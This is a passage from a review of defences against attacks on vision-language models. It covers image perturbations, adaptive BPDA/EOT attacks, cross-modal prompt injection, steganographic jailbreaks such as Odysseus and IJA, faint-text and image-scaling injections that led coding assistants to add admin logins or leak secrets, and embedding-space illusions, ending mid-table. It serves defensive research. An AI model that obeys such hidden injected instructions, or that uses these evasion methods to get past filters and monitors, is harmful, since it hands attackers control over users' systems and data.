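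It also did best on the newer models. On TextVQA at 4/255, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 4.36% to 56.16% and InternVL3.5-4B's from 18.28% to 67.20%. On clean images, it lowered accuracy by 4.22 points for Qwen and 1.58 for InternVL. Stronger smoothing reduced accuracy on text more noticeably than it reduced caption scores, so a company that uses a model to read small print would have to keep the smoothing mild.

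At larger budgets, several defences that had worked at 4/255 lost most of their protection. At 16/255, the budget VisInject used, robust LLaVA scored only 14.66 on COCO and AOM scored 12.28, while SmoothShift scored 83.47. At 32/255, SmoothShift still scored 61.88 on COCO, but its TextVQA accuracy had fallen to 24.18%. Frequency compression was only slightly lower on both, at 57.91 and 20.68%.

A company could also combine the two approaches. When Chen, Ouyang and Wu applied SmoothShift to CLIP models already trained with TeCoA or FARE, the models were more accurate under attack on all eight sets of pictures than with any other image-processing defence tested.

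### Did every defence face the same attack?

The comparison probably favours the defences that process the image, because the researchers built their attacks against the undefended model and only then applied SmoothShift or one of the eleven other defences. The tests were therefore defence-oblivious, meaning that the attacks were not adapted to the defences. The same is true of their comparison across eight types of attack.

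Robust LLaVA and AdPO have their own weights, and the study does not clearly state which model's weights the attacker used against them. The scores suggest that the attacks targeted the trained models directly. For robust LLaVA, the study reports COCO scores of 89.97 at 2/255 and 76.54 at 4/255, close to the 89.68 and 76.59 that Malik and colleagues had reported for their largest model. An attack built on ordinary LLaVA would probably have done less damage to a model with a different encoder.

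All twelve of AdPO's scores have a zero in the second decimal place, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had measured them in the same way as the others. They more likely copied the scores from AdPO's own published results, which would normally come from attacks on AdPO's weights.

If this is right, robust LLaVA's 76.54 was measured against an attacker who knows the defence and SmoothShift's 101.94 against one who doesn't, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which defence would do better against the same informed attacker. Fu and Zhang's survey has a similar weakness, because it concludes that training-free defences outperform adversarial training but reports no adaptive attack on the training-free ones.

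### Attacking through the defence: BPDA and EOT

An attacker who knows about an image-processing defence will want to run PGD on the defence and the model together. This can be difficult because some processing steps have no useful gradient and others change at random between runs.

Reducing the number of colour levels is one defence that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Rounding maps a range of values to the same level, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. With Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence to obtain the model's output, but replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Often the attacker just treats the step as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient isn't exact, but it can be close enough to guide the search.

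For random defences, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Instead of attacking one version of the processed image, the attacker looks for a change that works on average over K random versions:

maximise (1/K) · Σ L(F(T_k(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where each T_k is one random draw of the defence, such as a particular filter and shift. A larger K gives a better estimate of how the defence behaves but makes the attack slower.

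These methods became well known in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to use. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The broken defences included a set of image transformations that includes quantisation and TVM from the table above, and a method that randomly resizes and pads the image. A high score for such methods against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is therefore weak evidence that they work.

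Chen, Ouyang and Wu tested SmoothShift against informed attackers. In one experiment, attacks built for a particular shift worked best against that shift and were usually weaker against others. This supports choosing the shift at random, since an attacker could prepare for a fixed one.

The researchers then combined BPDA with EOT, calculating exact gradients where possible and approximating only the filter step, which has no exact gradient. The attacker drew new random versions of SmoothShift at every step, and the defence used a version that the attacker had not chosen. The researchers say this attack "partially circumvents" the defence. Accuracy on TextVQA generally fell further as the attacker averaged over more versions, but it stayed above that of the undefended model at both 2/255 and 4/255.

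At 4/255, this places SmoothShift's accuracy against an informed attacker between the undefended model's 10.92% and the 42.42% SmoothShift reached against an unaware attacker. Robust LLaVA's 14.94%, probably measured against an attack on its own weights, is in the same range, so it is unclear which of the two better withstands an informed attacker on this task. SmoothShift was more accurate on clean images, at 45.78% compared with 25.26% for robust LLaVA.

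DBD shows how much an adaptive test can change a result. For each image, this defence makes 31 altered copies, finds the average direction in which their CLIP vectors differ from the original's, and uses that direction to correct the original's vector. If the copies' vectors all shift the same way, DBD treats the image as attacked and makes the correction two and a half times as large. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, CLIP with DBD correctly classified about 99.4% of images under PGD at 4/255, but only 94.8% of clean images.

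DBD was more accurate under attack than on clean images, which should raise suspicion. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that their attacker used the correct label to compute the perturbation, which moved the image's vector directly away from the right answer, so DBD only had to reverse the direction. When the attacker used CLIP's own guess instead, accuracy fell to 94.1%, close to the clean figure.

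When the attacker used BPDA and EOT to attack through DBD, accuracy fell to 1.29%. With pixel changes limited to 1/255, on a different version of CLIP, it fell to 50.79%. DBD's detector still flagged about 81% of the images from the stronger attack, but the attacker was not trying to evade the detector. It may flag fewer images from an attacker who is.

### An image-only attack that changes the task

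Almost all of these tests measure whether an attack damages the answer. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that is closer to injection. The attack, CrossMPI, changes only the pixels but tries to make the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. In the COCO test, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the attacker wants the model to name the animal in a different picture, which is a sheep.

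The attacker optimises the image on one open model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The optimisation makes activations in the model's middle layers, which combine information from the image and the question, resemble those for the attacker's question and picture. Yang and colleagues then tried the images on other models. With the best source model for each target, the attack succeeded in 66% of cases on average across six target models and three datasets. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, the success rate was only 13% to 29%. Most of the others date from 2023, so the average probably overstates the danger to current models.

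The researchers tested five existing defences. They built the images on three different models and tried each set on five models, including the one used to build it. The table gives the highest ASR that remained among these 15 combinations. Without a defence, the highest ASR was 100% on every dataset.

| Defence | What it does | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the image at random | 24.51% | 38.83% | 35.29% |
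| Random rotation | Turns the image by up to 15 degrees | 22.55% | 34.95% | 38.24% |
| JPEG compression | Saves the image again at lower quality | 12.75% | 22.33% | 36.27% |
| SmoothVLM | Takes a vote over five copies with random pixels blacked out | 0.98% | 4.85% | 10.78% |
| DPS | Corrects the answer using parts of the image | 57.84% | 82.52% | 62.75% |

With SmoothVLM, a simple form of randomised smoothing, 0% to 1% of attacks still succeeded on COCO, and up to one in nine on TextVQA. DPS did worst, with a rate of 57.84% on COCO, and the highest rates for each dataset occurred on the model that the attacker had used to build the images. DPS may have done poorly because, after asking the model about cropped parts of the image, it asks for a final answer about the full image, which still contains the whole attack. It also gave almost no protection in the SmoothShift comparison.

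The good result for SmoothVLM needs some caution. In CrossMPI, the attacker uses EOT to prepare for some kinds of processing, optimising each image over rotated, rescaled, blurred and noisy copies. This may be why random rotation and resizing helped less on COCO and ImageNet than JPEG compression and blacked-out pixels, for which the attacker had not prepared. Nothing obvious prevents an attacker from adding copies with blacked-out pixels too, but Yang and colleagues report no attack tailored to any of the five defences.

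The sample also seems smaller than described. Yang and colleagues write that they drew 500 examples from each dataset, but 500 trials cannot produce rates of 0.98% and 57.84%, which match 1 and 59 successes out of 102. If the COCO rates come from 102 images, the true rate could be about 3% even where the measured rate is zero. All the COCO tests also used the same user question and target picture.

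SmoothVLM's five votes are far too few for a useful certificate. Even if all five copies give the same answer, its true probability could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. Voting also requires five calls to the model for each image. The study gives no figures for how the defences affect answers about clean images. Blacking out a fifth of the pixels may matter little in a photograph of a kitchen but much more in the small print of an invoice.

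Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on the wording of the user's question. Rewording the question before the model sees it, as PDA does, might therefore disrupt the attack without changing the image, but they did not test this.

### Damaged answers and chosen instructions

An assistant misreading an invoice is a very different failure from one paying the wrong account, and the main results for SmoothShift, the robust encoders and DBD concern only the first kind. Caption scores and accuracy fall when the model gives any wrong answer, whether or not that answer is useful to the attacker.

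Such results could understate a defence's value against injection, because a small disturbance to the pixels might stop the model from giving the account number the attacker chose, even if its answer is still wrong. In VisInject, most answers changed but very few contained any trace of the attacker's phrase.

They could also overstate it. Suppose a defence restores the right answer on 95 of 100 attacked invoices. A supplier who can choose among many altered copies still needs only one that makes the assistant schedule a payment, and an average over untargeted attacks doesn't show whether such a copy exists. CrossMPI comes closer to measuring this, but its target was the name of an animal or object, which is much easier to produce than an exact tool call.

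## What is known about defences against payloads hidden in an image?

A payload hidden in an image is a message, so something has to read it before it can affect the model. Researchers use "steganography" for three different arrangements, and how well a defence is likely to work depends on what reads the message.

Some payloads are hidden in an image's pixel values without a program to extract them. The best-known method changes the least significant bit (LSB), the last binary digit of each colour value. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary, and changing the last digit makes it 201, a difference nobody would notice. The last digits of many values can together spell out a command. Other methods adjust the wave patterns that JPEG files use to describe each block of 8 × 8 pixels, or train one neural network to hide a message and another to recover it. Without a decoder, any of these methods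 would work as an injection only if the vision encoder picked up the message by itself.

Other payloads reach the model because a program decodes them. The model may call a tool that extracts the message, or the software around the model may decode the data before passing it on. The model then receives ordinary text, so it doesn't need to perceive anything unusual in the image.

"Hidden" also covers legible text that people overlook, such as very pale letters on a white page or letters that appear only when software shrinks the image. The model reads these like any other text.

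| Payload | What reads it | Defences with good prospects | Defences with poor prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in pixel bits or frequencies | The vision encoder, unaided | Resizing, smoothing, JPEG compression | Filters that look for words |
| Data that a program decodes | A tool or other software | Limits on tools, inspection of the decoded text | Filters that see only the image and the prompt |
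| Text that people overlook | The model, by ordinary reading | Stronger contrast, OCR on the exact image the model receives | Steganalysis, mild smoothing |

These are expectations based on how each payload travels, and tests exist for only some of them.

Payloads in the lowest bits should be the easiest to destroy. Shrinking an invoice usually blends neighbouring colour values, which overwrites those bits before the model receives the page. An encoder also seems unlikely to be able to read them. The lowest bit flips every time a colour value rises by one, but the encoder's first step turns that small change into an equally small change in a vector, and ordinary training does not reward amplifying it.

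### Pathade's test of hidden commands

Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, reports that VLMs nevertheless obey such payloads. Pathade hid commands using LSB embedding, a frequency method and a neural network, and also split commands among all three. The tests covered GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro Vision and five open models. Pathade counted an attack as successful if keyword matching and semantic similarity gave clear evidence that the model had processed the command. The overall ASR was 24.3%, with 14.8% to 18.3% on the commercial models and 28.4% to 36.8% on the open ones.

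Pathade then tried three ways of processing the images before the models received them.

| Processing | ASR | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | |
| Median filter (replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours) | 16.8% | 31% |
| Gaussian smoothing (a soft blur) | 14.2% | 42% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 11.7% | 52% |

The frequency method makes some allowance for JPEG compression, but the study reports no attack rebuilt to survive a particular filter.

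Steganalysis did poorly. Three classical statistical tests detected between 34.7% and 41.2% of the altered images. Neural detectors scored 58.3% on the neural payloads, 52.7% on the frequency payloads and 48.1% on the LSB payloads. Pathade calls the last three figures detection accuracy. If half the test images were clean, guessing would score 50%. If the figures are instead the share of altered images detected, they mean little without the false alarm rate. It is also odd that the neural detectors did worst on the LSB payloads, because Pathade describes LSB methods as vulnerable to sophisticated steganalysis.

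### Do Pathade's figures fit together?

The neural method had the highest success rate, 31.8%, but Pathade doesn't explain how a VLM could read its payloads. The method is trained to produce images from which a separate decoder network can recover the message. The VLMs have no such decoder, and the training formula has no term for what a VLM does with the image. Pathade credits the method's success to training on the target models' internal features, but GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini do not expose those features.

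The LSB results are also hard to explain. After three rounds of compression, noise and scaling, LSB payloads still had an ASR of 11.2%, down from 18.9%. Yet *Odysseus* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of hidden jailbreaks, reports that JPEG compression alone makes LSB data irretrievable. If the message was destroyed but more than half of the successes remained, the models were probably responding to something else, or the scoring counted ordinary answers as successes. Commands in a harmless control group were scored as successes only 2.1% of the time, which makes careless scoring less likely. Hiding random bits at the same strength would have been a more informative control.

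Commands printed visibly on the image succeeded 8.2% of the time, a third as often as the hidden ones. This makes the result even stranger, because a hidden command is much harder to read and there is no obvious reason a model would be more likely to follow it. Safety training against visible commands might explain part of the difference, but when Chen and colleagues made their printed injections fainter, the success rate fell on all three commercial models they tested.

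Pathade calls the combination of the three methods synergistic, but its rate of 24.3% is lower than the neural method's 31.8% and almost the same as the average of the three separate rates, 24.5%. Splitting a command three ways could well make it harder to recover, which would mean that the methods hinder each other.

The results by model don't quite match the overall average of 24.3% either. The study gives rates for seven of its eight models, and these average 25.8%. If every model counts equally, the missing one, LLaVA-1.5-7B, would need a rate of 14.0% to make up the difference. That would be the lowest in the study and less than half the 34.7% reported for the larger version of the same model.

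Pathade tested whether the changes were invisible by asking 150 people to compare original and altered images. They picked out the altered one 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0%. This interval excludes 50%, so p must be below 0.05, yet Pathade reports a p of 0.089 and no significant difference from chance. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, which puts the result 2.9 standard errors above chance and gives a p of about 0.003. People could therefore detect the changes slightly better than by guessing, but not well enough for human inspection to be a useful defence.

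Other statistics conflict as well:

- One passage says that a chi-square test found nothing unusual in 94.7% of the altered images, and another that chi-square analysis detected 34.7% of them.
- A test for differences between the three hiding methods gives F = 87.3, where F compares the variation between methods with the variation within each. With 500 trials per method, each scored as a success or a failure, the reported success rates would give an F of about 12.
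- The abstract mentions 12 datasets, but the methods section names six.

The study's most favourable figure for a defence, a 73.4% reduction from four layers together, comes from a formula instead of a test. The layers are image processing, statistical detection, neural detection and monitoring of the output, with separate reductions of 23.7%, 18.9%, 32.1% and 28.4%. If they worked independently, together they would stop

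1 − (0.763 × 0.811 × 0.679 × 0.716) = 69.9%

of attacks. Pathade adds an interaction factor of 0.85, which gives either 59.4% or 74.4% depending on how one reads the formula, but not 73.4%. The layers' false-alarm rates run from 2.1% to 7.8%. If these were independent too, at least one layer would raise an alarm on about 17% of harmless images, so a clerk would have to deal with roughly one invoice in six.

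These problems affect the defence results as much as the attack results. If many of the counted successes didn't involve a model obeying a hidden command, the fall from 24.3% to 11.7% doesn't measure how well JPEG compression stops such commands.

An independent replication would help, but none of the other studies in this section is one, because each supplies a decoder in some form. The closest comparison is VisInject, which optimised its images directly on open VLMs but almost never elicited the target phrase. Pathade reports an ASR of 28.4% on BLIP-2, while in VisInject BLIP-2's answers never changed, although the model may not have been using the picture there. The two attacks differ, so VisInject is not a failed replication, but its results make a 24% success rate harder to believe for payloads that were not optimised on a VLM.

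### Odysseus: the user brings the decoder

Odysseus is a jailbreak, so the person sending the image is the attacker. Li and colleagues hide a harmful request in a set of pictures and give the model two functions. The model calls one to extract the request, so it never has to perceive the payload in the pixels. The request arrives in encoded form, and the model writes its answer in the same encoding. It then calls the other function to hide the answer in a new picture, which the attacker decodes.

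The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 on two sets of harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 78% when at least one of ten attempts had to succeed, and about 55% for a single attempt. They also ran four kinds of defence test.

| Test | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | OpenAI's moderation service checks the prompt and the image | Flagged 0% |
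| Steganalysis | Three detectors trained on six other hiding methods | Weak or no better than guessing |
| Image transformation | Six kinds of processing, each at five strengths | At least 92% of characters survived |
| Adaptive defences | Four detectors of harmful text check what the functions return | Flagged 0% |

Li and colleagues report precision and recall for steganalysis. Precision is the share of flagged images that held a payload, and recall is the share of payload images that the detector flagged. The last column below gives the false-alarm rate these figures imply if half of the test images were clean.

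| Detector | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator from the attack's own training | 36.9% | 11.8% | 20% |
| Xu-Net | 50.8% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Yedroudj-Net | 70.0% | 33.1% | 14% |

Xu-Net had high recall, but it seems to have flagged nearly every image. Only Yedroudj-Net was useful for distinguishing images with payloads from those without, and it missed two-thirds of the payloads. The researchers suggest that the detectors performed poorly because they had been trained on images from other hiding methods. A defender could train a detector on images from Odysseus, since the code is public, but the study doesn't report such a test. Its results therefore apply to a defender who has not yet seen the attack.

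The transformation test included cropping, resizing, random noise, colour changes, blacked-out patches and median filtering. The payload survives because the attack's training includes such distortions, and because the attacker sends three copies of the data and adds a code that corrects single-bit errors. Plain LSB embedding has no such protection.

Combining transformations was much more effective than using one. After three in a row, 90.7% of the bits were still correct, but only 40.0% of the characters were, because each character takes eight bits and one wrong bit can change it. A single transformation in this second experiment left 72.4% of characters intact, well below the minimum of 92% in the first experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

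Neither experiment measured how often the jailbreak still succeeded. Instead, Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the characters in the encoded requests, and the models still recovered 93% to 100% of the words. They did not repeat this with 60% of the characters wrong, which is roughly what three transformations produce. Combined processing might therefore defeat the attack, though it would somewhat reduce image quality. However, the extraction function runs on the attacker's own computer, so it may be able to use a copy that the provider never processed.

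In the fourth test, "adaptive" means that the defender knows about the attack. The adaptation was slight, because the detectors looked for harmful language in text that was still encoded. A monitor that read the model's step-by-step reasoning failed for the same reason. Li and colleagues discuss two defences that they did not test: decoding the text before checking it, and auditing the function calls. They argue that an attacker could keep changing the encoding, and that inspecting every call would be slow and difficult because tools return data in so many formats.

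An outside supplier who sends an invoice is in a weaker position, because the clerk has not installed the supplier's decoder. If the assistant can run code, the supplier could ask it to decode the picture, but the request would have to appear somewhere the model can read it. Steganography would hide the harmful command but not this request, which defences against written instructions could still detect. A company can also stop the assistant from running unapproved decoders, or track where decoded text came from so that it never counts as the clerk's instruction.

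### A jailbreak that may not need its image

*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats the user as the attacker. Its method, IJA, hides a harmful request in an image by least-significant-bit (LSB) embedding and sends the image with a harmless-looking prompt that asks the model to recover the message. On one set of 750 requests, with up to five attempts each, the attack success rate (ASR) was 91.2% on GPT-4o, 95.1% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

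The only added defences were a text filter and an image filter, both language models instructed to look for unsafe content. They had almost no effect. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack success rate was 95.07% with the filters and 95.33% without them. The unfiltered figures are all multiples of 1/150, so that test probably used a smaller set of requests, and the 0.26-point gap could easily be chance.

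The filters' failure is unsurprising. The image filter's instructions covered content such as violence and drugs, none of which appears in the altered picture. The study includes no steganalysis or image processing. Saving the picture again as a JPEG would probably have erased the message, and is the obvious experiment to add.

Erasing the hidden message from the image might not have stopped the jailbreak, though, because the prompt template also gives the model that message as a string of binary digits, in case it can't access the image. In one published reply, an InternVL model wrote that it used the string because it couldn't access the image. The researchers tested which components matter, but they removed the rewritten prompt and the LSB embedding together, so we can't tell how much the image contributed. One could find out by sending a clean image with the same prompt.

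One example in the paper suggests that this kind of decoding is difficult for models. GPT-4o produced gibberish when asked for a hidden three-letter word, and gave the right word only after the researchers made the instructions more exact. A model that needs this much help with three letters is unlikely to decode a whole command without being told to look for it.

### When the company's own software decodes the payload

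An attacker doesn't need to supply a decoder if the victim's software already has one. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Floats*, test this with arrays of numbers instead of images. In their simulated pipeline, the attacker controls only the numbers in a submitted file. Trusted code turns those numbers into a report, which a model then summarises.

In one study, researchers ran 14,400 attacks on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their strongest text defence scanned both the original file and the report for injection. It caught every payload written as plain text, but the best-hidden payload still succeeded in 94.3% of attempts. That payload escaped detection because the file contained only numbers and the report broke the decoded text into short fragments that the scanner did not recognise. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's marker appeared anywhere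 in the output, even in a refusal, which is easier to achieve than an exact tool call.

A simple check for the format of the fragments reduced the attack success rate to zero, as did checking whether the numbers made sense for their stated purpose. Sinha and Chavan warn that the format check works only for this way of presenting the text. Their pipeline is artificial, and they do not claim that companies use the same decoding step.

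The equivalent for invoices would be software that reads a QR code or an image's metadata and adds the contents to the prompt. Smoothing the image would help little, because QR codes are designed to stay readable when damaged. The software should check that the decoded data has the expected form, such as an account number of the right length, and discard anything else.

### Text that people overlook

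Very faint text needs no decoder and has worked on recent models. DeepKeep, a security company, announced an attack called InkJect in July 2026. Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the company put near-invisible instructions in images in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which would have given the attacker full access to the site.

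DeepKeep found GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all susceptible. Davison reports that success varied between models but gives no rates, so the account shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The account also comes from a vendor whose products are meant to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues' tests are more informative about how often attacks work on different models. In those tests, faint text often worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro but never on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

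Davison mentions white text on a white background. The letters must differ slightly from the page, because if the two whites were identical, the pixels would contain no text. A defence can exaggerate that difference. If the page has a pixel value of 255 and the letters 250, stretching the range from 240 to 255 across the whole scale widens the gap from 5 to 85, which OCR software and people can both see. On a scanned invoice, this would also bring out creases and stains, so it makes more sense as a separate check than as a change to the image the model receives.

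DeepKeep also reports that skewing the text or distorting its perspective defeated scanners based on OCR, while the models could still read it. Adjusting the contrast would not solve this problem. A filter is safer if it reads at least as well as the model it protects, which suggests using a second VLM to extract the text, as Chen and colleagues did. This closes the gap in reading, but the filter must still decide which words are malicious.

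Text can also escape notice because nobody opens the file. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, reports another demonstration, from July 2026, in which a harmless-looking picture could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. The attack, GhostCommit, arrives in a proposed change to a project's code. Antipov (2026), in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, writes that the change can pass review without comment and that an AI assistant leaks the project's secrets days later. TechNews' *惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密* (2026) says the change gets through because AI reviewers are less alert to images than to code.

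Steganalysis does little against such a file, because the instruction may not be in the low bits. The reviewer has to examine the same material as the assistant, so the review should cover the project's images if the assistant will later open them. Images that no task requires can be kept out of the assistant's reach.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Trail of Bits demonstrated image-scaling attacks, whose success depends on how the software shrinks an image. Suppose it shrinks an invoice to a quarter of its width and height, so that each new pixel replaces 16 old ones. If it keeps only one pixel in every 16, an attacker who alters that 6% of the page controls the whole small image, while the other 94% still looks like an invoice. If it averages all 16 equally, the attacker can make a new pixel 80 levels darker only by darkening the old ones by an average of 80 levels, which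 would make the text visible at full size.

Averaging is therefore a defence in itself. Smoothing can have a similar effect, but only if it happens before the image shrinks, because it then mixes the altered pixels with their unaltered neighbours. After shrinking, the hidden text is ordinary text, and a mild blur will leave it readable. An OCR filter will miss the hidden text if it reads the full-size upload. One could also shrink the image by two different methods and compare the results, which should look almost the same unless someone has prepared the image for one of the methods.

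Trail of Bits' own advice is to avoid shrinking images or to show users what the model receives, which removes the mismatch more directly. These recommendations come without measured success rates for attackers who adapt to them. A company that uses a hosted model may not know how the provider resizes images, but it can resize them itself. If it shrinks the page by averaging pixels, to a size that the provider accepts unchanged, it can inspect the smaller image and send that exact image to the model.

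## How well do defences protect the model's internal representation of an image?

In embedding-space injection, the attacker picks a target, such as the caption "a signed approval", computes its vector t, and looks for the pixel change δ that solves

maximise cos(E(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the image encoder and ε the perturbation budget. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. PGD can solve this problem as it solves the earlier ones.

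The formula does not include a task. In many systems, an encoder turns the image into a vector, and a second program uses that vector without receiving the pixels. The same doctored invoice can therefore mislead a sorting program or a captioning program, and the supplier does not need to know which one the clerk's firm runs. A VLM is harder to attack because it usually receives many patch vectors, and an attack that moves the image's overall vector may not move all of those in the same way.

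### Search and retrieval

Search systems are exposed for the same reason. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks material from a collection and gives it to the model along with the user's question. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for images, which is to return the k images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query image's vector.

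An attacker can tamper with either side of that comparison. *FAIRP* (2026) alters images in the collection so that they rank higher and displace useful evidence. In the clerk's firm, a doctored invoice in the archive might keep turning up in searches for something else. Checking that each caption fits its image would not expose the attack, because the system writes the captions itself and they stay correct. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead alters the image in the user's query, which makes the search return irrelevant material from an unaltered collection.

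### Adversarial Illusions and its countermeasures

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in this general form in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They tested it on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open encoders that place images, text and sound in one shared space. For each of 100 photographs, they randomly chose an unrelated target label. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, ImageBind matched 93% of the photographs to the attacker's label and AudioCLIP matched 90%. With changes of at most 4/255, both figures were 100%.

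The attack is easy partly because real photographs match their correct labels only weakly. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between the two is 0.29. The attack reached 0.57 at 1/255 and 0.96 at 16/255, so a doctored picture can match "a dog" far better than a real photograph of a dog does.

A closed encoder offered limited protection. The researchers optimised images on open encoders, and 3% of these worked unchanged against Amazon's Titan. Refining the images by querying Titan, about 18,000 times per image on average, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 42% on 50 images. This cost about a dollar per image at Amazon's prices.

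JPEG compression, the first countermeasure tested, nearly stopped the ordinary attack on ImageBind. The attack was then rebuilt with a smooth approximation of JPEG inside the optimisation, much as in BPDA.

| Attack | Defence | ASR on ImageBind | ASR on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | JPEG compression | 5% | 27% |
| Prepared for JPEG | None | 72% | 98% |
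| Prepared for JPEG | JPEG compression | 88% | 94% |

Almost all of the protection disappeared once the attacker expected the compression.

The second countermeasure, a detector, makes slightly altered copies of an image, for example by blurring or flipping it, and compares their vectors with the original's. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for ordinary illusions, which made them easy to tell apart. But it was 0.78 for the illusions prepared for JPEG, even though the researchers had not optimised them against the detector. The reported spreads suggest that a threshold halfway between 0.78 and 0.88 would miss more than a quarter of these illusions and flag nearly a quarter of clean images.

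Zhang, Jha and colleagues also considered certification, which would guarantee that no change to an image within a set limit moves the image's vector far. They argue that no single limit is right, because a smaller one leaves room for attacks and a larger one forces the encoder to treat different pictures as alike. In one of their examples, changes of about 0.3 of the full pixel range leave the picture recognisably the same, while in another, changes of that size turn it into a different picture. They expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks but did not test this. FARE later did lower accuracy on clean pictures.

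### Breaking the Illusion: rebuilding the image and taking a vote

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) purifies the image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The code includes randomness, so each rebuilt version is slightly different. The defence makes ten versions, runs the rest of the system on each, and returns the most common answer. It uses an existing VAE and requires no training.

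The test used doctored photographs from the *Adversarial Illusions* benchmark. ImageBind computed each photograph's vector, a second model generated a new picture from that vector, and a classifier labelled the new picture. The table shows how often the classifier's first choice was the attacker's label and how often it was the correct one. The figures in brackets show how often each label was among its top five choices.

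| Defence | Attacker's label, attacked images | Correct label, attacked images | Correct label, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% (90%) | 0% (0%) | 42% (66%) |
| JPEG compression | 0% (2%) | 25% (50%) | 37% (55%) |
| Horizontal flip | 0% (2%) | 17% (39%) | 45% (66%) |
| Random shift, rotation or similar | 0% (1%) | 32% (56%) | 36% (61%) |
| VAE, one version | 0% (2%) | 22% (47%) | 43% (67%) |
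| VAE, vote over ten versions | 0% (2%) | 43% (68%) | 46% (73%) |

The defence lowered the attack's success rate from 62% to zero and slightly improved results on clean images. However, simply flipping the image also lowered the rate to zero. These illusions were so fragile that the test can't show which defences stop the attack best.

A vote over ten VAE-rebuilt versions of an image restored the correct answer more often than a random shift or rotation, but a single rebuilt version did so less often. Akbarian and colleagues seem to have used only a single run of each simpler method. A vote over ten random shifts would be a fairer comparison, and might do as well. Part of the gain on clean images may also come from averaging out the randomness of the picture generator.

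The vote takes more computation than the study suggests. Akbarian and colleagues put the VAE's added time at 0.3 seconds, less than 2% of the 18 seconds that the rest of the system takes. But they also describe the rest of the system processing every version, which would mean ten runs instead of one. As with randomised smoothing, voting also suits labels better than sentences. All the images were photographs, not documents.

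### Could the attacker optimise through the generator?

Akbarian and colleagues gave the attacker access to the VAE and let the attack optimise through it. They counted an attack as successful if the cosine similarity to the target reached 0.8 within 3,000 steps. Attacks generally reached that similarity in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but every attack failed with it, and most stayed below 0.19. The threshold was strict, because attacks on the undefended system had typically begun to work at about 0.52, but 0.19 is well below that too.

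This is better evidence than most purification methods have, but it calls for caution because the study's explanation is that the VAE disrupts the flow of gradients to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences that had worked this way, and the study describes no attack that uses BPDA or EOT. It mentions that adaptive attacks broke MagNet, an earlier defence based on a similar network.

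### Does the distance between image and text predict an attack?

Two studies from Cisco, a network equipment company, use vectors to explain why written attacks succeed. *Reading Between the Pixels* took 1,000 harmful prompts, rendered each as an image in twelve type sizes, and told four VLMs to follow the instructions in the image. These are jailbreaks, not injections. For each image, the researchers computed

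d = ‖u − v‖

where u is the vector of the image and v the vector of the same prompt as plain text, both scaled to length one. Since d² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), a small distance means a high cosine similarity.

The attack succeeded more often when the distance was smaller. The correlation r between distance and ASR ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the VLM and on which of two embedding models produced the vectors. An r of −1 would mean that all the points lie on a downward-sloping line.

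Each correlation rests on only twelve points, one average per type size. Much of each correlation comes from the two smallest sizes, 6 and 8 pixels, because the models often couldn't read them. From 10 pixels upwards, the ASR hardly changed while the distance kept falling. The correlations below are recalculated from the published averages without the two smallest sizes, using distances from the embedding model JinaCLIP.

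| VLM | r, all twelve sizes | r, 10 pixels and above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | 0.8 |
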